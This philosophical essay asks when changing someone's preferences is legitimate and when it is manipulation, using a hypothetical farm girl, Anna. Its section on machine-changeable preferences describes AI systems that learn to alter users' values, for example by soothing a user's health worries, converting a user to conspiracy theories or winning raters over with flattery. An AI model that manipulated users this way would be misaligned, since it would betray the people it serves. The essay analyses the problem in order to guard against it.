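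Bykvist argues that we risk contradiction if we hold that desires determine what is good for a person and also that she must prefer what is better for her. Suppose the city is the better life for Anna. Then she ought to prefer it wherever she lives, but on the farm she doesn't. If the farm is better, the same problem arises when she lives in the city.

His solution is to count only how a person feels about the life she is leading while she leads it. This removes the 3 and the 2 from the table and leaves the 7 and the 9, so Anna should leave, provided the scores are comparable. It also gives a sensible answer about the man who would be soured by parenthood. His childless life is better for him, at 120 against 12, even though he would go on slightly preferring life as a parent.

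The drawback is that Anna's horror at the woman she might become counts for nothing. Bykvist's standard also implies that the dean in Mele's story has done Beth good if, once brainwashed, she enjoys philosophy more than she enjoyed her old life. Bykvist can accept this and still condemn the dean, because whether a change is good for Beth is a different question from whether the dean may impose it on her. But then we can't use his standard to decide whether a change of values was legitimate.

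### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew describes deliberating for a long time about whether to adopt a child. He came to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The self that makes a decision does so for all of them, so it should use a weighted average of the scores they give each possible life. The average for each life includes only the selves who would exist in it.

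If Anna stays, her values don't change, so the farm scores 7 whatever weights she uses. The city's score mixes the 3 from the Anna of the farm years with the 9 from the woman she would become. If the farm years have weight *w*, the score is:

3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

This is more than 7 only if *w* is less than one third. In his examples Pettigrew gives the present self a weight of three quarters, which would put the city at 4.5, so Anna should stay. She should also stay if the weights are equal, which would put the city at 6. Weights could also be proportional to the number of years each self lasts. If Anna lives to eighty and leaves at thirty, the city scores 6.75, so she should still stay, though only by a small margin. If she leaves at twenty instead, it scores 7.5, so she should go.

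Pettigrew places some limits on the weights. He thinks each self should normally count for something, and a future self should count for more if the decision will especially affect her. A past self who made sacrifices may also have a claim. But Anna may give less weight to a self in whom she doesn't recognize herself, and none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. This seems less reasonable given that the elders taught Anna what to find abhorrent. If they persuaded her that city people are wicked, she can give no weight to the woman she might become, and the city then scores 3.

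A nudge passes Pettigrew's revised test if the person's weighted scores favour it both before and after. Suppose Anna always gives three quarters of the weight to her current self. The visitor's nudge fails because the city scores only 4.5 before she leaves, although it would score 7.5 once she was there and she would approve. A nudge from the elders to keep her at home passes because the farm beats the city by 7 to 4.5 both before and after. The test therefore favours nudges that keep Anna as she is.

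Other numbers give the opposite result. Pettigrew scores the reluctant adopter's childless life at 12 and his life as a parent at 8, but supposes that he would value parenthood at 128 once he had the child. Three quarters of 8 plus one quarter of 128 is 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes. This is odd, because Pettigrew introduced the case to show that the original standard approved of nudges it shouldn't. Even with averaging, a strong enough later attachment can outweigh the earlier self's values. On these figures, the nudge would pass if the later self had little more than a thirtieth of the weight.

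Pettigrew doubts that Anna can settle which self should judge by asking which values she would prefer to have, because such second-order preferences tend to change along with the others. Anna now prefers to be someone who loves the farm, and in the city she would prefer to be someone who loves the city. Endorsement theorists therefore have to say *when* a person must endorse a preference for it to be her own. A contented addict passes if it is enough to endorse the preference while having it, but many devoted parents fail if they must have endorsed theirs beforehand. Even Christman's test of alienation could give different results before and after the move.

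### Learning to care

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire values gradually, by working at it, rather than changing all at once from one finished self into another. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving. The student doesn't love it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony.

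Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, meaning that she acts for the sake of a value she knows she grasps only in part. She can't give a music lover's reasons for being there, because those reasons don't move her, but she isn't just after a good grade either. She expects to understand the value better later, and she regards her present boredom as a shortcoming.

This lets us call some changes of value rational from the person's own point of view. In the table of scores, we treated Anna's 3 for the city as her settled opinion, but an aspiring person doesn't fully trust her own low score. Anna might hear a cello at the market, feel that she is missing something, borrow a few recordings, find them dull and keep listening. If she leaves for the city five years later, the earlier Anna will have helped to bring about her new values, so they won't simply have overruled the old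 ones. Ruth may have come to the farm in much the same way, after years of singing hymns on Sundays before she could mean the words.

Callard gives the later self a kind of authority, because the student looks to the music lover she hopes to become for a full explanation of why the effort was worthwhile. But a recruit to a cult may do the same. He sits through meetings he doesn't understand, trusts that understanding will come, and eventually believes that it has. Callard treats aspiration as learning, so she can say he was wrong to think there was anything to learn. Someone who thinks preferences make things valuable can't easily say this, and would have to find the fault in how the cult changed him.

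Aspiration also doesn't help the visitor much, because Anna doesn't aspire to anything in the city. He can play her a recording and see whether it interests her, but he can't aspire for her.

### Preferences that a machine can change

Computer scientists face the same problem when they train AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, because changing what people want may be easier than giving them what they want now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, the assistant may instead learn to soothe her worries about her health. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the start.

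Researchers usually model such a system as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system tries to get the highest total. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with one that can change, and call the result a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
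- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns world *s* and person θ into world *s*′ and person θ′.
- *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person gives to this step when she is in state θ.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world, and different versions of her can score the same step differently. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by the scores of every version that the system could bring about. Anna's case is ambiguous in this sense because her present values favour the farm and her later ones would favour the city.

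To get a verdict we have to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. The third column of the table applies each of them to Anna's scores, for a system that can either leave her on the farm or move her to the city:

| Criterion | Whose scores count | Anna | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | city, if she lives there long enough | it pays to make people easier to please |
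| Final reward | the person at the end | city | any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | farm | it locks in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | the person as she would have developed without the system | farm | the system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | farm | it often allows only inaction |
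| Myopic reward | the person now, for the next step only | farm | quick tricks still pay, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | one version chosen as correct | depends on the choice | someone has to choose, and the system may still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | every version she could become | farm | it often allows only inaction |

The real-time criterion comes closest to judging each life by the person living it. Suppose Anna would take five years to change in the city, and would score each of those years at 3 and every later year at 9. After fifteen years the city's total would be 15 + 90 = 105, the same as fifteen years on the farm at 7 a year, and from then on the city would be ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences who cannot return to the first after changing. If her long-run average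 score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Anna's scores meet this condition because 9 is greater than 7.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, and he scores his first exposure at −100. The converted Bob always wants to see them and scores each further exposure at 100. Under the real-time criterion, converting him is worthwhile from the third step. Under the final criterion, it is worthwhile immediately, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. They think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final criterion. People rate an answer after reading it, so flattery may already have won them over.

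If Bob is already a believer when the system first interacts with him, a system that goes by his initial scores will keep him a believer and convert him again if he recovers, so using initial scores is less safe than it looks. It can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. A system that goes by his initial scores will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him. The natural shifts and privileged criteria can fail in the same way.

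Systems that plan only for the short term avoid slow campaigns of influence, because the benefits would come too late to count. But a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait, even though its users will trust it less afterwards. Planning further ahead can stop it from serving clickbait, but also gives it an incentive to influence users more slowly. No planning horizon is guaranteed to avoid both problems.

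ParetoUD, a rule devised by Carroll and colleagues, allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person must find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This would permit much teaching and therapy that everyone would welcome. It can't permit moving Anna from the farm to the city, because her present self objects. If the system had first met her in the city, the same rule would have kept her there. Requiring both selves to agree didn't settle the question earlier, and ParetoUD settles it only by treating whatever is already happening as the default, which the elders could happily accept because they influenced Anna first.

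Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story while keeping the same numbers can reverse our reaction. We recoil when the system converts Bob to conspiracy theories, but most of us would be pleased for him if it gave him violin lessons that he dreaded beforehand and loved afterwards. Anna's four scores would likewise fit a woman who finds her vocation or one recruited by a cult. A criterion based only on the scores cannot distinguish these cases. Carroll and colleagues leave open which influences are legitimate. The researcher Nora Ammann would answer that question by looking at the process of change.

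### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, whereas AI systems that people use every day can't help influencing them. They propose that a system should try to improve people's lives within five limits:

1. *Inner coherence*: it should not set a person's wants, goals, commitments and values against one another for long.
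2. *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
3. *Bounded influence*: it should not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: it should not increase her factual errors where these affect what she wants.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

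In their version of reflective endorsement, only the final self judges the change, so on its own the test has the same weakness as asking people after a nudge. Beth would pass, and so would the man the government bullied into adopting. The other limits are meant to catch such cases. Epistemic integrity adds to the eight criteria, none of which covers whether the system told the truth. It would rule out the visitor's forged letter even if Anna ended up grateful for it.

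Bounded influence is harder to get right. One of the ways Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring how far preferences have moved is to add up the differences in the scores. Anna's score for the farm would fall by 5 and her score for the city would rise by 6, a total of 11. They want to limit both the total influence and its speed, but their formulas are stricter than that. The limit on speed actually caps the distance from the baseline at every moment, so with a cap of 5 Anna could never make this change, even over forty years. The limit on the total adds up the distance at each step, so ten years of living with her new values, counted yearly, would add 110 points toward the limit, however freely she had come to them.

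The baseline matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They admit that how people would have developed without the system is a poor baseline when that development already includes harm, such as addiction or discrimination. If the baseline is Anna's life under the elders, undoing her fear of the train would count toward the system's limit, while leaving the fear alone would not.

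A limit that actually applied to speed would have a different fault. Someone could tell Anna in an afternoon that the elders burned her brother's letters, and she might never see the farm the same way again. Epistemic integrity would favour telling her, but the speed limit would count against it. Yet the elders spent fifteen years instilling her fear of the train, which is slow enough to satisfy almost any limit.

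## Whether persuasion can be told apart from manipulation

The elders spent fifteen years shaping what Anna wants, and the visitor hopes to undo some of that in one year. Both have to choose what she sees and when. Even an honest visitor can't show her the whole world at once, and what she sees first may affect how she takes the rest. She may approve of the result either way, but perhaps only because the process shaped the preferences she judges it by, so her approval doesn't show whether the visitor informed her or steered her.

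### Ten true facts

Suppose the visitor knows ten facts that bear on Anna's choice, all equally important to her. Five favour leaving (for example, a music school in the city takes adult beginners) and five favour staying (for example, many people who left the community are lonely). Anna counts the facts on each side as she hears them. Like most people, she doesn't deliberate for ever, and once one side leads by three she makes up her mind and stops listening.

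The visitor can get her to leave by beginning with three facts for leaving, or to stay by beginning with three for staying. He can also be less obvious. If he tells her facts in the order leaving, staying, leaving, staying, leaving, leaving, leaving, the lead for leaving goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, and she leaves. She has heard facts from both sides and might well call him fair. He has told no lies, but the full set of ten facts is evenly split, and an elder could have used the same facts to keep her at home just as easily.

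If the visitor shuffled the facts instead, there would be 252 ways to arrange the five for leaving and the five for staying. In 45 of them leaving gets three ahead at some point, in another 45 staying does, and in the other 162 neither does. Anna would leave about 18 per cent of the time, be persuaded to stay about 18 per cent of the time, and otherwise hear all ten facts and remain undecided. By choosing the order, the visitor guarantees a result that shuffling would produce only about 18 per cent of the time.

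Anna's rule is invented, and only experiments, including recent ones with chatbots, can show how far anyone can steer real people. In one way the example understates the visitor's power, because he also picked these ten facts out of thousands. Velleman pointed out, too, that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how someone represents it.

The visitor might say that he can't be blamed for choosing an order, since he has to use some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This answers the visitor's excuse well, but it doesn't tell us which choices of order are like bumping the rival. Teachers also choose the order of their lessons deliberately, and we don't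 usually accuse them of manipulation.

### The novel and the bliss machine

Carlsmith describes two harder cases. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that reading it would convert you too. The novel contains no falsehoods and no obvious errors of logic. You could see it as brainwashing or as revealing a more compelling way to live, and if you read it, you would take the second view.

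In the other case, which Carl Shulman suggested to Carlsmith, people spend time in machines that make them blissful. The machines reward their brains so strongly that they regularly come to think time in the machine is the highest good. You would come to think so too, although you now care more about other things. The machine might give you an addiction that you endorse, or it might show you how good such experiences really are for you.

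A person with full information would presumably have read the novel and would know what the machine is like. Anyone who defines a person's values by what she would want with full information therefore has to decide whether these experiences inform her or corrupt her. A definition of manipulation might help. The table applies five candidates to the visitor, the novel and the machine:

| Account | Influence is manipulative if... | Visitor | Novel | Machine |
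|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | it works without the person's reasoning | no | probably not | probably |
| Trickery | it aims at a state of mind that the influencer thinks faulty | only if he thinks the order misleads her | depends on the author | depends on the maker |
| Hidden influence | she is unaware of it and couldn't easily notice it | yes, unless he tells her | no, if she knows what it does | no, if she knows what it does |
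| Indifference | the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show her reasons | depends on why he chose the order | depends on the author | yes, if the maker only wants customers |
| Any content | the same method would have worked for any message | partly | no | unclear |

### Bypassing reason and tricking it

The clearest examples of bypassing reason are largely imaginary, such as a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. If only this kind of influence is manipulative, the visitor isn't manipulating Anna, because he relies on her to weigh what he tells her. But then most people who nag, flatter or play on guilt aren't manipulating anyone either. A definition that covered all influence that isn't rational would be too broad. It would include graphic pictures, which can put people off smoking without telling them anything new, and dressing up for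 a job interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like at work.

On the wider definition, the novel may be manipulative because it makes egoism attractive without arguing for it, but then so are many novels that have made their readers kinder. The machine more plausibly bypasses reason, since it changes people's values by rewarding them. However, Carlsmith stipulates that its rewards are the same in kind as those of travel, good food or romantic love. Few people reason their way into loving someone, and we don't usually think the person they love has manipulated them.

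The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit their victim's ability to reason, rather than bypass it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This fits the visitor's method, which would fail if Anna didn't reason at all. But to apply Renzo's view, we need to know what she has reason to do. The ten facts are evenly balanced, so neither leaving nor staying is clearly a mistake. At most, she leaves with more confidence than the facts justify.

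In his 1996 account, often called the trickery account, Robert Noggle says more about what goes wrong. He thinks that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, so the visitor manipulates Anna if he thinks all ten facts deserve equal attention but makes sure she attends mainly to those on one side. But Noggle judges by the influencer's own ideals. If the visitor sincerely believes that the facts for leaving matter more, he does not manipulate her. Nor did the elder who told Anna when she was five that girls who take the train go to hell, provided he believed it.

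Other philosophers ask whether the resulting state of mind is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. On this version, the sincere elder manipulated Anna if there is no hell. The test is less useful for the novel and the machine, because to tell whether either is manipulative we would first have to know whether egoism is a mistake or whether bliss is the highest good. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can accept that. But if a person's true values are whatever she would arrive at under good conditions, we can't use them to identify manipulation, because we must already know what counts as manipulation to say which conditions are good.

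Pressure is a further difficulty. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a man who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he cooked. He seems to be manipulating her, but he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) covers such cases by treating manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure against her better judgment makes a mistake, even if she believes nothing false. But regular users of the bliss machine don't act against their better judgment, because the machine has changed their judgment too.

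### Hiding the influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The visitor does the same without technology, by exploiting Anna's habit of making up her mind early. On this account, he could stop manipulating her by telling her about the habit and explaining that he began with the facts that support leaving. She could then ask to hear the rest before deciding.

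That would be good advice for him, but Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that some manipulation is perfectly open. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. A man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and is open about hoping she will relapse. Anna's mother could make her feel guilty about leaving just as openly.

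Openness doesn't settle Carlsmith's cases either. He describes a reader who knows beforehand that the novel will make him an egoist. The reader would learn nothing new from a warning on the cover, and he would still have to decide whether to trust the person he would become.

Withholding a fact is a more specific kind of hiding. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers people who use only truths and good arguments to persuade others of something they sincerely believe. Suppose the visitor knows that many people who leave the community are lonely. He thinks this would mislead Anna, because she makes friends easily, so he deliberately leaves it out. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* if Anna has no compelling reason to expect such omissions. The term wouldn't apply if the visitor had introduced himself as an advocate for the city, because Anna would then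 know to ask Ruth or the elders for the other side. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong. It treats Anna in a way she hasn't agreed to, and it works only because she doesn't know about it.

Breakey doesn't count it as rational manipulation to put some facts first or emphasize them more, since nobody has time to say everything. This is reasonable in a short conversation, but with a listener like Anna, putting a fact last can have the same effect as leaving it out, because she will have stopped listening by then. Breakey partly anticipates this, because he does count it as rational manipulation when someone buries facts in the small print in order to suppress them. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse in long discussions, and a visitor with a whole year has time to talk about loneliness.

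### Not caring about reasons

Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that manipulators choose a method because it will have the effect they want on someone, not because it helps that person see her reasons. In one example, a politician finds that voters care about the environment and wins their votes with good arguments for protecting it, but doesn't care about it herself. Klenk thinks that she manipulates them even though her arguments are sound. A useful test is whether she would have switched to another method if this one had shown the voters no reasons. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but dropped the word because manipulators often plan very carefully.

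This is convincing in the case of the elders. According to the notebook Anna might have found, they made the children afraid of the train because fear would keep them at home. Klenk also thinks that parents often manipulate small children, and that this becomes less acceptable as they grow older. A mother who distracts a two-year-old from the road with a song has done nothing wrong, but she should explain traffic to him when he is six.

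The account also covers influence that nobody exactly intends. Klenk's example is YouTube's system for picking the next video. Its function is to keep people watching, and its choice doesn't depend on whether a video gives them any reason to watch. Similarly, a company that built bliss machines only to attract customers would be manipulating those customers.

The main drawback in Anna's case is that the verdict depends on the influencer's motives. Imagine two visitors who tell her the same facts in the same order, starting with her brother. One starts there because Anna has worried about her brother for ten years and will find it easier to take in the rest once she knows he is well. The other has calculated that this order will change her mind. Klenk can say that only the second visitor manipulates her, and that seems right as a judgment of the two men. But Anna hears the same words from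 both and forms the same preference. If we want to know whether that preference is really hers, it would be strange for the answer to depend entirely on what the visitor was thinking.

Klenk also needs to explain what it means to reveal reasons. He allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do it if it makes someone more likely to respond to the reasons she has, so good novels can do it too. But we can't decide whether the egoist novel reveals reasons to its readers without knowing whether they have any reason to be egoists, which is what we wanted to find out.

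### Methods that would work for any message

Carlsmith credits Shulman with discussing a test that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever message it carried, that counts against it. A speaker or a pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything looks like a poor source of values.

The visitor does fairly badly on this test, since his method could have led Anna to stay as easily as to leave. But the result still depends partly on the facts. If only two of the ten facts had favoured leaving, no order could have put leaving three ahead. His method therefore lets him decide the outcome only when the facts are fairly evenly balanced, which is probably when people most want advice.

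Carlsmith points out that some ordinary attachments fail the test. You would have become just as attached to a different home town if you had grown up there, and Anna would have loved other hymns if she had learned others. People usually object to a speaker who can convince people of anything because his success has nothing to do with the truth. That objection doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value.

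The novel raises the opposite problem. It may convert people only through what it says about egoism, in which case the test would give no reason to object to it. Carlsmith worries that full information might include other ideas that can take over a mind in this way but would be harmless if their message were changed. The bliss machine is harder to classify. As Carlsmith describes it, people come to prize the machine itself. If engineers could attach the same reward to sorting gravel, and people then came to prize that, the machine would look much more like a method for instilling any value.

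In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks we call influence manipulation when we can see it as operating someone like a machine. Several features contribute to this, such as exploiting a person's weaknesses or hiding what one is doing, but none is required, so there is no sharp boundary. The visitor's influence has some of these features when he arranges his facts to exploit Anna's habit, and would have more if he also frightened her. Cohen's account fits ordinary use of the word better than the stricter definitions do, but it doesn't settle borderline cases.

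### Three ways to love jazz

Nora Ammann approaches the problem from the side of the person who changes. She asks what makes a change of values legitimate, and compares this to the way political philosophers judge institutions by their procedures. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively, and slowly comes to love the music.
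- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it. Within weeks they are obsessed.

Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both now love the same thing. Ammann thinks the main difference is how much each of them determined the process and could correct its course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult worked to weaken Elsa's ability to do so. Finley falls in between. They could have closed the app, but they hadn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company that chose the videos may have cared more about keeping their attention than about broadening their tastes.

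These conditions work well for the cult, but they can miss cases like the visitor's. Anna can interrupt him, ask questions or go home whenever she likes, but she doesn't ask for the other facts because she thinks she has heard enough. Being able to correct course is of little use to people who can't tell that they need to. Carlsmith's reader can close the novel on any page, and the bliss machine may have an unlocked door, but both experiences change whether people want to stop.

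One reader of Ammann's argument brought up antidepressants, which alter the brain directly and can change what a person cares about, yet are often welcome. Consent might explain why they are welcome, but people can consent to things whose effects they don't foresee. Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a rope bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, but thinks that ignoring legitimacy risks much worse. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account, and wants to test it on parenting and education. Those will be difficult cases because small children determine very little of what happens to them.

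Ammann also thinks it can be wrong to *prevent* a legitimate change. If Anna had begun to wonder about music and the elders had taken away her recordings, they would have left her values unchanged but interfered with her ability to develop them. The visitor can use this argument to ask the elders to stop burning letters, without claiming to know what Anna would decide after reading them.

### What Anna might have wanted without the visitor

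Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, takes a different approach in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. Nesov accepts that the values Anna ends up with depend heavily on the path her life takes. But the collection of all the lives she might have led doesn't depend on which one she actually leads. We can remove the lives in which someone rewrites her brain, or in which she meets a superintelligent AI or an extraordinarily skilled swindler. Her decisions across the remaining lives, taken together, show which decisions are legitimately hers.

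Another writer on the forum takes this to mean that powerful advisers may not even show a person a list of values to choose from unless she would also have met the same list in some life without a powerful persuader. For Anna, we would have to ask whether she could have come to want the city without a visitor who knew exactly how to persuade her.

The 252 arrangements of the facts are a small model of such a collection. In 45 of them Anna decides to leave without anyone planning it. If a change is legitimate whenever she *could* have reached it without a powerful persuader, the visitor may steer her to the city, because she might have chosen it by chance. The elders may steer her home for the same reason. But if we take the arrangements together, as Nesov proposes, the most common result is that she can't decide, and the rest divide evenly between leaving and staying. The visitor then couldn't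 claim that she would have decided to leave anyway. This reading seems better, but it doesn't help Anna decide.

The elders are a harder problem. If they count as powerful persuaders, we have to imagine an Anna who grew up without them, and she might have little in common with the actual one. If they don't count, they influence every life in the collection. Nesov would mostly leave such questions to the decisions that the person makes within those lives, so her decisions would determine which lives belong in the collection. There may then be more than one collection in which her decisions support that same collection. The same problem can arise when an idealized person chooses her own procedure.

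Nesov's earlier post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that your decisions remain yours even if something else can predict them perfectly. One commenter replied that someone who can predict your response to every input, and can choose the inputs, controls what you do. The commenter compared this to putting a kettle on a lit stove, where a person controls whether the water boils but doesn't direct each exchange of heat inside it. Nesov answered that strong manipulation replaces you with something else, so it can't show what *you* would decide. That is plausible for rewritten brains, but less so for Anna after she learns seven true facts, since she would still seem the same woman to everyone who knows her.

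### Free will and the wish to be left alone

In 2026 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that these attempts keep failing because our ordinary idea of manipulation is confused. He says we picture a person's will as an uncaused source of action. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back past your will to Bob's, and say that he used you. If you press it for your own reasons, we trace the action back only as far as your will.

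But your reasons have causes too, such as your biology, your upbringing and whoever spoke to you last. The better someone understands those causes, the harder it is to find where influence stops and your own will takes over. A visitor who knows nothing about Anna's habit can give her the facts in any order and leave the decision to her. Once he knows about it, he can foresee what she will do after hearing them in each order, so by choosing the order he knowingly chooses what she will do.

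Byrnes adds that our choice of words often reflects whether we like the result. We say our friends gave counsel and our opponents manipulated people. For this reason, Byrnes worries that an advanced AI might sincerely try not to manipulate anyone and still gradually change people's values towards its own goals, while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

Several readers thought the argument relies too much on free will. One pointed out that we can describe deception without it, as spreading falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another person false beliefs, so that she acts in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences instead of her own. Another noted that engineers can say what a control system aims at without supposing that its aims have no causes. Byrnes replied that a confused everyday idea can overlap with a precise one, and that arguing over whether they are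 really the same is pointless.

The readers seem right about lies. The forged letter gives Anna a false belief about her family, no matter how many causes her wants have. Byrnes's argument is much stronger against the hope of finding wants that Anna had before anyone influenced her. The visitor who tells only the truth is the difficult case for both sides, as another reader conceded. You can probably steer someone with unsettled preferences while making all her beliefs more accurate.

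### Three attempted repairs

Byrnes considers more precise replacements for the ordinary idea. One is to compare what a person comes to want with what she would have wanted if the adviser had done nothing. The AI researcher Max Harms proposed this as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage an AI from even talking to people about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that the proposal was meant to protect only what people want for its own sake, so an AI could still tell you that the shop is closed, which changes your plans but not your values. He added that he does worry about an AI that could warp his values by telling him a series of facts.

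This is a good reply, and it would let the visitor tell Anna that her well is making her ill. But it would stop him from playing the cello for her if she might come to love it, and such experiences were the main point of the tour. Like ParetoUD, it also favours the elders because they influenced Anna first.

We could also compare the person with a version of herself who has unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Advice would count as counsel if it moved her towards that version's conclusions, and as manipulation if it moved her away from them. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure that the conclusions are well defined, or that we would like them. With infinite time to think, a person might go mad. He also doesn't know how to build an AI that would care about anything so abstract. A simpler difficulty in Anna's case is that her ideal reflection has to begin with some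 facts in some order, so we would need to know which orders are manipulative before we could use that reflection to define manipulation.

One reader suggested combining the results of many possible paths of reflection, much as Nesov does, and accepted that the person's values would have to determine which paths count. Another, more doubtful, imagined a mind-reading interpreter who guides a busload of strangers around Italy. The country is large and the trip is short, so there may be no true itinerary for the interpreter to discover.

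The repair Byrnes finds closest to our intuitions is an adviser who gives relevant information without caring what the person ends up wanting. A visitor who shuffled his facts would be such an adviser. Byrnes rejects this repair because nobody can explain a new and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants an AI that behaves like a disagreeable but helpful expert, who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct the confusion. Such an AI would be trying to bring about certain beliefs, and people's beliefs affect what they want.

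Klenk's account depends on an adviser being able to care whether Anna understands without caring whether she leaves, and good teachers often seem to manage this. But an adviser who can foresee that Anna will leave once she understands the city can't aim at her understanding without knowingly causing her to leave. One reader observed that the expert would be hard to distinguish from an equally patient believer in a conspiracy theory or a religion. Both want to clear up what they see as confusion, and the elders would say the same of themselves. Another reader proposed letting an AI aim at changing people's beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often limited to the short term. Such rules might help, but somebody would have to decide what to permit.

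Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no precise definition that would be useful for AI. Another reader agreed that there is no sharp line, but thought people could still judge particular cases well enough to get results they would be happy with. I think this is right about the visitor, who is not superintelligent and can predict Anna only roughly. He doesn't need a theory of free will to tell her what he hopes she will do, avoid frightening her, and mention the facts he would rather she didn't hear.

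He could also alternate with an elder, each offering one fact from his own side. Neither side would ever lead by more than one, and Anna would hear all ten, however partisan the two men were. This wouldn't help much if one of them were a far better speaker. She could also miss facts that suit neither of them, such as that she could take a job in the market town and still be home in time for the singing.

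## What people do when shown the alternatives, or changed without noticing

Researchers can't run an experiment in which people learn everything and then choose how to live, but they have studied people in situations that partly resemble it. Some tried another way of life, or heard the other side of an argument, before making up their minds. Others had their answers secretly switched, or talked to a chatbot with hidden instructions, and many of them came to hold views that someone else had given them.

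### A year outside the rules

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid cars and much other modern technology, let their children try other ways of living before deciding whether to accept baptism. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) describes this custom, called *rumspringa*, or running around. Starting at sixteen, Amish children are free of the church's rules for a year or more and can try cars, alcohol and rock and roll. Nobody belongs to the church without expressly choosing it.

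Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish people live in North America, and that on average at least 85 per cent of Amish children choose to join the church as young adults. In an interview published by Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson gives about the same percentage and thinks even fewer people have left in recent years. Anderson's research draws on records of roughly 90 per cent of the Amish.

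Amish people who leave can lose their families, so an 85 per cent retention rate is less impressive than it would be in a fair test of their way of life. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) explains that someone who never joins the church will see less of her family and get less help from them. If she joins and later leaves, the church excommunicates and shuns her, which often cuts her off completely. The retention rate therefore includes anyone who would rather leave but stays because she can't bear to lose her family.

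Rumspringa also shows young people only a small part of the outside world. A girl who spends it riding in cars and going to parties learns little about what it is like to work as a nurse or live among people who have never met her family. She probably left school at about fourteen, so she would need years of study to become a nurse.

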